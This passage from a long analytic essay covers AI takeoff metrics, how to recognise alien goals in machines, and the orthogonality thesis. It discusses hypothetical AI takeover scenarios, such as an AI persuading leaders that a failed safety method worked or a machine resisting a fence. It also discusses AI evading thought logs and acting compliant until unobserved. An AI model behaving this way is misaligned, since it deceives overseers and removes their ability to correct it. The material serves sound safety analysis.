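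Hanson's historical case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI develops the same way, capability will spread through the economy as it grows, and Hanson's graph will track that growth fairly well. But if one system can supply most of the insights itself, the graph may show very little until late in the process.

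### The machine superoptimizer

By 2012 the usual word for Good's machine was "superintelligence". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) replaced it with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a very capable machine, whatever its goals.

They did this because "intelligence" has too many pleasant associations. In the psychological studies they cite, people link intelligence with being creative, careful and socially competent, and think intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest or unreliable. Chinese ideas of intelligence often include modesty and perseverance. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute part of this to the affect heuristic, the tendency to draw conclusions from feelings. People like intelligence, so they assume that an intelligent being has other good qualities.

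Researchers can make the same mistake. J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this correlation may come from human brains and human societies, so it tells us little about a machine with neither.

The new term "superoptimizer" leaves out several assumptions. A superoptimizer whose goal is to make paperclips may lie in order to make more. It need not ever decide that it has made enough, or change its mind when someone gives it a good moral argument. It may not be conscious, or even understand anything in the sense used by the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program can handle symbols correctly without grasping what they mean. Its ability to achieve its goals is no evidence of whether it is honest or conscious.

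Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, the definition also covers agents that don't seek reward. Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a machine whose goal is to bring about a certain state of the world. A machine whose only goal was reward might tamper with its own reward signal, and they doubted it would become superintelligent.

Still, "optimizer" suggests an agent that pushes one quantity as far as it will go, like the paperclip machine, and an agent can be very capable without doing that. The quarry machine's goal might be exactly 400 kilometres of pattern, after which it would stop, but it could still outbid the town for water until it got there. Yudkowsky had already warned during the debate that calling humans or evolution optimizers is only an approximation, because neither has consistent preferences.

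### Doubling times

Many forecasters prefer an economic definition. The best known comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. As Kokotajlo restates it in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The table shows two imaginary worlds that both start with an output of 100.

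| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 100 | 115 | 140 | 165 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Fast takeoff | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 116 | 232 |

Output doubles in year 6 in both worlds. In the slow world, it has already doubled between years 0 and 4, so people have had several strange years to prepare. In the fast world, growth stays at an ordinary 3 per cent until year 6. The slow world is richer at every date after the start, so "slow" here means gradual rather than late.

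Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses a related threshold. She thinks of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. If growth started at 3 per cent a year, it would rise to 30 per cent, which would double output in just over two and a half years.

These definitions work well for an AI that makes things people want, but they can fail for the quarry machine. Suppose that in its first year the machine earns 2 million dollars by translating documents, spends it all on gravel and electricity, and lays 10 kilometres of pattern. In the second year it earns and spends the same amount but lays 1,000 kilometres. It has become a hundred times more productive at pursuing its only goal, but measured output has not changed.

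In the third year the machine starts to dig its own gravel and make its own solar panels. It no longer needs money, so it stops translating. Its customers lose a service, its suppliers lose a buyer, and measured output falls just as the machine begins to take over more land. Statisticians estimate the value of some things that people produce for themselves, such as owner-occupied housing, from the prices of similar things. They might value the solar panels this way, but they couldn't value the patterns, because nobody sells anything like them.

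### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that growth is a poor guide even for more conventional AI. In his view, what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This loss may be gradual, and it may come well before any open conflict.

Advances in AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two may depend on different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them. To speed up the whole world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and automate many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than human workers. But one very expensive system might be enough to gain political control. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and holds the real power behind a political faction's leaders. Running it for a year would cost less than a thousandth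 of 1 per cent of world output.

The AI might not need to govern. If its makers' safety method had failed, it might only need to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked and that the method's critics were paranoid, which many respected people would be saying anyway. In another of his scenarios, rival powers keep their best AI secret and don't sell it, so economic growth stays ordinary while the technology advances quickly.

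Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. Yet world output seems to have been on much the same path as in antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Anyone who waited for it to accelerate before worrying about conquest would have waited far too long. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison. One weakness is that world output, as an average over the whole planet, hid a shift in power that someone counting ocean-going ships and fortified harbours would have seen coming.

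Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return. He counts a takeoff as slower if there are smaller failures to learn from, AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange, with many important things happening fast. This definition is closer to what people care about than a doubling time, but much harder to apply. Observers could disagree about whether the world is strange enough, and people might recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

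### Reasons to keep watching the economy

Economic figures are published often, and people with very different views about AI can check the same numbers. Estimates of world output also go back thousands of years, so Hanson could compare the effects of farming and industry. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for optimization power.

Gaining power also usually takes resources. Data centres need chips, electricity and land, which someone has to sell or surrender. In the quarry example, measured output missed the patterns but included the gravel for as long as the machine bought it. Analysts can therefore learn much from what AI systems and their owners buy, as well as from what they sell. Purchases are already where AI is easiest to see in the American national accounts. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that investment in information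 processing equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, while the economy was growing at about a tenth of that rate.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over, so useful AI should raise growth first. He replies that automating enough work to speed up growth might mean automating, say, 30 per cent of what people do, and the abilities needed for a takeover could easily be among that 30 per cent. This shows only that growth might come second, which Kokotajlo accepts, describing his scenarios as possibilities. He also agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a much better guide than world output. Share prices respond to what investors expect, so they can rise years before output does. But they would reveal little about an AI if no investor expected its achievements to be sold.

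### Mathematics and output in late 2026

The two kinds of measure gave very different results at the end of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal versions of the company's Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

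Over the same months the American economy grew quickly, but within its usual range. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At that pace, output would double in about sixteen and a half years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 per cent a year. The economy had already grown at 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, before the wave of mathematical results.

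Output per hour of work should be more sensitive to machines that replace human effort. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it grew 2.1 per cent over the year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, then revised this to 2.4 per cent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020, but quarterly figures are often volatile. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

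Even the 4.3 per cent depends partly on how statisticians handle prices. The first estimate was 3.4 per cent, and software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment. IANS, in *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), reported that the software revision came mainly from new price data. Statisticians estimate the real quantity of software by dividing spending by a price index, so a lower index raises the estimate even though the programs themselves haven't changed.

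Cost explains part of the gap. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems after trying about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, computing for the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Nobody was selling the theorems, and the spending was far too small to notice in an economy that produces tens of trillions of dollars a year.

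The theorems may also have had little practical use so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to calculate the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split a signal into its frequencies. Going by the formula alone, the speedup on a billion data points would be less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson still expects the new ideas to have practical value once people understand them. If he is right, the economic figures don't yet reflect that value. If the ideas turn out to have few uses, the flat figures are accurate, and a machine can be superb at proving theorems without gaining much power over anything else.

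Work on computer security gives some support to this second possibility. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes a rise in reported software vulnerabilities, with AI accounting for most of the extra reports on the widely used programs cURL and OpenSSL. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly, and the increase tends to be smaller for more severe flaws. The number of discoveries can therefore grow much faster than their consequences. The paper also finds that mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the value of the extra work is hard to quantify.

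A large jump in capability can leave almost no trace in output for at least several months. The comparison is weaker evidence about alien goals, because humans share the goal of doing mathematics. People chose these problems, had wanted many of the answers for decades, and knew at once that something extraordinary had happened. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", but its members could read the theorems and see why others cared about them. If an AI made equal progress toward an inexpressible goal, there would be no list of famous problems to measure it against, so observers would have to notice the progress through its side effects or through the kind of tests that a new conveyor makes possible.

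Neither set of figures shows how close the world is to a point of no return. The mathematical results are relevant to one of Kokotajlo's conditions because OpenAI and Anthropic both produced major ones, so no single project was alone in the field. The results don't show how either company's models would behave in a conflict with people.

### Forecasts by capability and by growth

Good's forecast was about capability. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument for the feedback loop did not depend on that date, but his mistake illustrates how little we can infer about timing from a plausible mechanism.

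David Roodman fitted a model of economic growth to ten thousand years of world output, and its median projection reaches infinity in 2047. Output can't become infinite, so the model must break down by then. Kokotajlo calculates that growth on this path would be fast enough to count as transformative by about 2037. He doesn't think anyone should use the projection to predict AI, because the growth would be an effect of AI, not its cause. He compares doing so to predicting how much fossil fuel people will burn by extending a graph of global temperatures.

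Christiano has described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo dates the start of that revolution to 1760 and the clear rise in world growth to around 1850, a gap of 90 years. At Christiano's speeds, the gap would last between about eleven months and nine years. If events comparable to the colonial conquests came before the rise in growth, as they did the first time, even a slow takeoff could leave people little time to react after growth rose.

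Some people argued to Kokotajlo that, because progress is usually continuous, anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8 per cent a year by 2025. World output grew by much less than that in 2025. Anyone who accepted the argument would then have had to lower their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2032, just months before AI began to solve famous open problems.

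## Telling that something has a goal when the goal makes no sense to us

Anyone who calls the quarry machine skilful assumes that it is trying to do something. A critic can object that if nobody can make sense of its goal, the machine may not have one and may just be moving gravel around in a complicated way.

### The rock problem

Someone could claim that a rock wants to lie exactly where it lies. The rock would then always succeed, and the claim would fit everything anyone has ever seen it do. If a capable agent must succeed at many kinds of task, the rock isn't capable, but this requirement doesn't settle whether the rock is an agent with a single, easily achieved goal.

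Measuring optimization power against what would happen by default removes part of the problem. If nobody touches the rock, it has perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of being in the same place tomorrow, so it scores only about 0.0014 bits for staying there. It would score 20 bits if we instead treated all 1,048,576 places where it could lie on the quarry floor as equally likely.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a lectern to make a similar point. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett objects that this predicts nothing new, because people already knew the lectern would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

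As with the coin that supposedly wanted its own sequence of tosses, attributing a goal to something is justified only if it helps us predict something. If the rock wanted to be in its old position, it would go back after someone rolled it ten metres away, and it doesn't. Saying that the rock wants to be wherever it happens to be adds nothing to what physics already predicts. But if visitors move a row of glass rods in the quarry, and by morning the machine has put the rods back and blocked the path the visitors came by, a goal explains both actions. It also lets us predict that the machine will repair the next row someone moves.

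An agent with a goal tends to find another route when something blocks its way. A marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl always takes the route gravity gives it, and stops if that route is blocked. So returning to a position isn't enough by itself to show that something has a goal.

### The alien machine

Yudkowsky discussed a harder case in a blog post of 7 November 2008, which *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence* later reopened for discussion. A traveller on another planet finds a machine of gleaming chrome. It has fast, perfectly meshed gears and, like the alien machinery in Yudkowsky's earlier example, superconducting cable. The traveller can't guess what the machine is for, but sees at once that something intelligent made it. This seems to count against Yudkowsky's account of intelligence as the ability to hit small targets, because the traveller doesn't know what the target was.

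As with the cable, he answers that the traveller recognises solutions to smaller problems. Metal is hard and keeps its shape, so it suits anyone who will want the same thing tomorrow as today. Gears carry force from one place to another, which is useful if generating force in one central place is more efficient than generating it everywhere. Most randomly shaped gears would jam or fly apart, so a set that meshes is a small target, whatever the force is used for.

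This works only if the aliens' goals have some regularity. Suppose an agent wants a new random pattern of lit and dark street lamps every second, and needs a minute to change one lamp. The lamps will match its current goal no more often than they would by chance, and durable tools won't help. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could detect an agent whose goals were pure noise, and that such an agent could not achieve them. He compares this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which also depends on a complete lack of order.

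To recognize a goal, the observer must also expect some goals to be more likely than others. Someone who sees aliens make cheesecakes in many places, year after year, will conclude that they like cheesecake. But if the observer had thought every possible set of goals equally likely, the cheesecakes wouldn't be evidence of anything, and the dust on a desk would look as designed as the machine.

The undetectable agent matters little to the argument about AI, because an agent that can't achieve anything isn't capable. A goal with hidden order is more troubling. Suppose the caretaker of the street lamps follows a secret code. A short rule produces the patterns, but they look random to everyone else, and studying the lamps alone may never reveal that anyone is choosing them. The caretaker still needs a ladder, spare bulbs and a timetable, which an observer can recognise.

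### Gears without an engineer

Some commenters thought Yudkowsky had come close to the watchmaker argument. The clergyman William Paley, who gave the best-known version, argued that a watch implies a watchmaker, so living things, which are even more intricate, imply God. One reply was that Paley correctly observed that living things are highly optimized but drew the wrong conclusion. Alien engineers are a much less extraordinary explanation than God, since we know the universe produces intelligent life.

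Another commenter pointed out that evolution has made gears, electrical generators and conductors without any intelligence. Young planthoppers, for example, have interlocking teeth on their hind legs, and electric eels can stun their prey with electricity they generate. The traveller can therefore infer optimization, but needs more evidence to infer an intelligent engineer.

To choose between the explanations, the traveller has to compare how likely each one makes the gears. Suppose an intelligent builder would produce something like them once in a thousand objects, and natural forces once in a billion. Even a traveller who began by thinking natural forces a thousand times more likely than a builder should then conclude that a builder is a thousand times more likely. Darwin's theory undermined Paley's argument by showing that a natural process could produce intricate organs fairly reliably,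 which raised the probability of finding such organs without a builder.

Complexity alone is a poor guide to whether something was made with a goal. Describing the position of every grain in a heap of mud would take an enormous amount of information, but nobody thinks someone arranged the grains. A salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron is much simpler to describe, but somebody probably cut it, because salt naturally forms cubes.

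The Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* denies that there is any abstract difference between intelligence and weather. It relies on the principle of computational equivalence, the hypothesis that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. A space probe could send signals into a storm, record how the storm changed, and carry on something like a conversation. On this view the storm is an alien intelligence, though we have no obvious way to attribute purposes to it.

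If the principle is right, sophisticated behaviour is no evidence of a goal, but the traveller relies on the fact that the gears do a recognisable job that most arrangements of the same metal would fail to do. One commenter objected that even this involves guessing at a purpose, since a bomb that held together would be badly made. That seems right, but the guesses in Yudkowsky's method are about instrumental goals, such as moving force or electricity, which are easier to identify than final ones.

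A comment in *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence* raises the possibility of alien "bees" that build the machines by instinct. Their machines would probably all look much alike, as honeycombs do. But the quarry machine designs a new conveyor when an old one breaks. The new design is also better evidence of the machine's own goals than any component that people put into it. An efficient chip in the machine reveals its designers' aims, just as a watch's gears reveal the watchmaker's. To find out whether the machine has goals of its own, observers have to look at what it makes and does when circumstances change.

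### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we start with what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, although the prediction fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

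For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and there is nothing more to having them. He argues that goals do not exist only in the observer's mind, because how well the stance works is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to adopt it.

He illustrates this with Martians who know enough physics to predict the path of every particle on Earth. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians foresee each movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with much the same effect on the market. Martians who don't notice this have missed a real pattern, however good their predictions are.

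Observers can use the intentional stance to look for an unknown goal, but for very simple systems, many different goals fit. A thermostat's mechanism could equally well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to temperature. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, it would be suited to fewer other jobs, and fewer interpretations would fit its internal states. By this standard, the quarry machine has fairly definite beliefs about gravel prices and roads, but its final goal is still uncertain. It might care about the patterns or only about melting glass.

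Dennett's basic rule is to credit a system with the desires it ought to have. For people, the list begins with survival, food and comfort, and an observer needs a special explanation to add something bizarre. An AI has no obvious reason to want food, so the explanation has to come from how people trained it or from what it does. But the test is still whether attributing the goal helps predict behaviour, and the observer doesn't have to see the goal's appeal.

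Observers can only partly describe an inexpressible goal, for example by saying "it wants something that requires glass rods in long rows". This description might predict the machine's purchases for years but not where it will put the next rod. Dennett allows for patterns with gaps, and he accepts that two interpretations may work equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

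### The principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could begin to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language, a task he called radical interpretation. To know what the speaker's words mean, the interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes, but finding that out requires understanding the words. Davidson's solution was to assume from the start that the speaker is right about most things, as far as the interpreter can judge.

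People often interpret each other, in small ways, by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true. For example, ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ in the position of the rear mast. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch go by and admires the "yawl", the friend probably uses the word differently and hasn't misjudged where the mast is. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity, and wrote that charity is "forced on us" because interpretation can't start without it. Lepore (1998) explains in *Conceptual schemes* that any interpreter who succeeds by this method will conclude that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own.

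Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea of a language that nobody could translate into ours. To recognise an activity as speech, we need reason to think the speakers believe and intend particular things. It is hard to see how we could identify such detailed beliefs and intentions without translating what the speakers say. So any evidence that the activity is wholly untranslatable also seems to be evidence that it isn't speech.

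Davidson thought this too quick, since it might only define languages as things we can translate, so he added an argument about truth. An alien system of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable". But the best account of truth he knew, by the logician Alfred Tarski, relies on translation. On Tarski's account, for example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concluded that we don't understand what it would mean for a sentence we could never translate to be true.

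An interpreter from another planet wouldn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian claims to be translating Plutonian. We would have to ask how we know that the Saturnian is translating, and whether we have understood the Saturnian word that we take to mean "translating".

Davidson's argument is about language, but the same reasoning casts doubt on claims that a machine has inexpressible goals. If we can't state anything that a machine believes or wants, it is unclear what could justify saying that it wants something. The argument is much less of a problem for the other two kinds of goal. An unknown goal is easy to state once someone identifies it. A machine that wants titanium cubes can agree with people about the price of ore, the melting point of titanium and the day of the week, and so much agreement makes its strange desire easy to recognize.

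The argument also leaves some room for inexpressible goals, because Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally if most of it succeeds. People can understand the quarry machine's invoices and its complaints about late deliveries, but not the patterns. A machine that was unintelligible in every respect could hardly negotiate with suppliers. But Davidson also denied that evidence could force us to attribute such a failure to different concepts rather than different beliefs. Observers might therefore never be justified in calling the machine's goal inexpressible rather than not yet identified.

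### A child at a chess match

Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson's view makes reality depend on what humans can conceive. Someone with a permanent mental age of nine could never grasp some truths that other people understand. Similarly, minds far more capable than ours might grasp truths that we never could.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this unconvincing because it explains why most people believe that some truths may be beyond them, but doesn't answer philosophers' reasons for doubting that belief. Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate on the board. The child still can't follow, and tests show that the child will never follow any but the simplest cases. Yet the explanation uses only concepts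 the child has, such as a king and a move.

A goal could therefore be beyond human understanding even if it can be put into words. The quarry machine's goal might be an arrangement of rods whose exact description fills ten million pages of ordinary words. People could translate every sentence and still have no idea what the machine was trying to achieve. Davidson's argument doesn't apply here, because it concerns what people can translate, and they can translate this description.

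### From computations to goals

Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour. In a 1974 reply, the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares the two approaches and adds one for AI, which starts from a system's computations, including its structure, internal activity and history, and also considers relevant facts about its environment. Nobody has known enough about a human brain to carry out Lewis's project, but engineers can record almost everything that an artificial network does.

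Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Detecting which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system with "kill" and "humans" active might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Finding a complete thought isn't enough either, because a system that represents the outbreak of a war might believe that the war has begun or want it to begin.

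Theories of what internal states represent draw mainly on evidence about what in the world tends to produce a state (information) and what the state makes the system do (use). Use is especially important for goals. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true.

This helps explain why goals are hard to find with probes, which are programs trained to recognise what a network's internal activity represents. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then used probes to identify from its activity which squares held black pieces, and they could check the results against the board. Goals usually have no independent record to check against, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to them.

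If the methods improve, internal evidence could distinguish between two unknown goals that have so far led to the same behaviour. It might also help with inexpressible goals. Lewis wanted to describe Karl's beliefs and desires both in Karl's language and in ours. Chalmers allows that there may be contents neither language can express, and suggests that new notation might capture them imperfectly. Davidson would presumably ask why we should call such a state a goal. One possible answer is that the state steers what the machine does. Engineers could check this by altering the state and seeing whether the machine's behaviour changes.

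Chalmers proposes a broader category of goal, which even a thermostat can have, for anyone who thinks that only minds can want things. He doesn't claim that any of this would make AI safe, since a sophisticated system could find ways to evade the log.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is without first identifying its goal. An early method, which Shane Legg helped devise in 2018, calculates the probability that a system is better described as an agent than as a mere device. The method was tested only in small grid worlds.

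Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to calculate. They start with a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every situation, and compare two ways in which it could have come about:

goal-directedness = probability of the policy if someone picks a random goal and solves for it ÷ probability of the policy if someone picks actions at random

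If a policy is equally likely beforehand to have come from a goal or not, and a classifier gives it a 90 per cent chance of having come from one, its score is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. A 50 per cent chance gives a score of 1. A policy can score highly without suiting any particular goal the observer has in mind.

Xu and Rivera represent goals as rewards for reaching certain states or making certain moves. They are especially interested in sparse rewards, which are available in only a few places, because an agent has to plan ahead to collect them. They generated 10,000 toy worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which an agent could always stay where it was. For half of the worlds they calculated the best policy for a set of rewards, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

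The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach. Goal-directed policies stayed put less and kept more states within reach. A more complicated neural network did little better than a simple statistical classifier.

This measure gives a sensible result for the rock problem. If exactly one of the four actions in each state means staying put, a randomly chosen policy will stay put in all ten states about once in a million times. But if the only reward is in one state, and the agent can get there from anywhere, a policy of never moving earns nothing when the agent starts in any of the other nine. Solving for a goal of this kind would almost never produce that policy, so it gets a score close to zero. Never moving is the best policy only if no reachable state is worth moving to, and few random goals have that property.

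Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model made by Meta. They trained copies of it on maths problems, correcting some copies on one randomly chosen token (a word or word fragment) in each text, some on ten, and others on all of them. A classifier learned to tell the one-token copies from the all-token copies by their internal activity. It could also do this for copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token copies in between. This is much weaker evidence about goals than the toy worlds provide, because the classifier detected a difference in training, and a model that received fewer corrections may not plan further ahead or have stronger goals.

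### The case against an objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure it criticizes, from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), counts a mouse in a maze as directed toward cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it is trying to get cheese.

Some of their counterexamples resemble the rock. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The same is true if a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse reaches it whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system gets no credit for a goal it can't affect, which seems to answer the stone example. The black hole example may depend on how the modeller sets up the problem. But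 in all these cases the behaviour makes no difference to the outcome, so it unsurprisingly reveals nothing about a goal.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat now or to save the cheese for later. An experimenter can offer mozzarella or move the cheese to another maze, but every test leaves finer distinctions to draw. A modeller has to choose which ones to include, and the score depends on that choice.

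Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the raw weights to a second program, which identified each network's task no better than chance. They conclude that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that a goal leaves no common trace. They admit that the kind of program they used may have caused the failure. The experiment also left out behaviour. Anyone who gave the networks examples from both tasks could probably have told most of them apart by which examples they sorted correctly.

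Rajcic and Søgaard are still right that every score depends on a model of the system, just as optimization power depends on a default distribution. Dennett would agree that observers choose how to describe a system, but would insist that whether their predictions succeed is a fact about the world. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

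### Goals as a convenient description

Perhaps an AI's "goals" are only a convenient way to describe its behavior. As with the heat-seeking missile, that would not make the AI's effects any smaller, and the description could still be useful. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but can be tricked into taking a worse one. Nobody thinks lightning wants anything, but describing it this way helped to protect Dennett's water pump.

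Observers can also predict some effects without deciding what the goal is. *Detecting Intelligence with an Unknown Objective* (2017) considers a town whose roads branch out from the centre, where some drivers wander at random and others take the shortest route to a destination. Someone who knows nobody's destination can still tell many of them apart, because a purposeful driver typically heads toward the centre first and then away from it. If the town has four equally large districts that connect only at the centre, about three quarters of trips between random addresses must pass through it. Closing the centre would therefore delay most purposeful drivers, wherever they are going. The post applies similar reasoning to energy, money and time, which are useful for many purposes.

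The reply is harder to defend when circumstances change. The quarry machine has laid 300 kilometres of pattern so far, and the following three descriptions all fit its behaviour.

| Description | Water use next month | At 400 kilometres | If people fence off the gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants as much pattern as possible | High | Carries on | Looks for a way round |
| It wants exactly 400 kilometres | High | Stops | Looks for a way round |
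| It repeats a fixed routine and has no goal | High | Carries on | Stops |

All three descriptions predict that the town will be short of water next month, so we don't need to choose between them for step 3 of the argument. But step 4, on who prevails in a conflict, depends on what the machine does at the fence. The first two descriptions predict that it will work around people's efforts to stop it, and the third predicts that it won't. Describing the machine as goal-directed doesn't have to reveal anything about its inner nature, but the description must still predict correctly what the machine does when people get in the way.

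The town could test the machine by putting up a fence, but a capable machine might recognise the test. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for cheese. When one walks away, the other can't tell whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. A machine that leaves the fence alone for a month may have no goal that the fence obstructs, or it may be waiting for people to stop watching. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations and record what they do without assuming that they want anything. They acknowledge that a simulation may not match the way people later use the systems. The simulation would also have to be convincing enough that a machine with a reason to wait could not tell it from the real quarry.

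## Whether a more intelligent mind would keep goals that seem senseless

Many people doubt that a powerful AI would keep a silly goal. They would expect a machine that can outwit a town over water and gravel to notice that laying glass rods in a desert is a waste of effort. If they are right, a very capable AI would outgrow its alien goals, and step 2 of the argument would fail.

### The orthogonality thesis

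Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to capability.

The standard example of an AI with a seemingly pointless goal is the paperclip maximizer, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became capable enough, it would turn all the matter it could get, including people, into paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.

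Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent has a reason to become less efficient if it wants to impress people who would prefer it that way, and no agent could function if its goal was so unwieldy that it needed twenty years to check what the goal was. Armstrong sets aside both kinds of goal and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other final goal, even an unachievable one such as disproving a basic law of logic.

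Armstrong defends a weaker claim about agents that people could actually build, which is that high intelligence constrains their final goals very little. He thinks his arguments make the stronger claim more likely for these agents but don't prove it.

The thesis resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. The belief that it is raining makes people take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, learning more facts would never by itself give a machine a new final goal. But Bostrom's thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate on their own. An agent might have a stronger desire that overrides those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also work so differently from people that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

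### Making cubes for money and for their own sake

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for the thesis with an example about titanium cubes. A mind paid to make cubes and a machine that simply wants them would do the same planning, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that for every mind that could make cubes efficiently for pay, there is a possible mind that makes them for their own sake.

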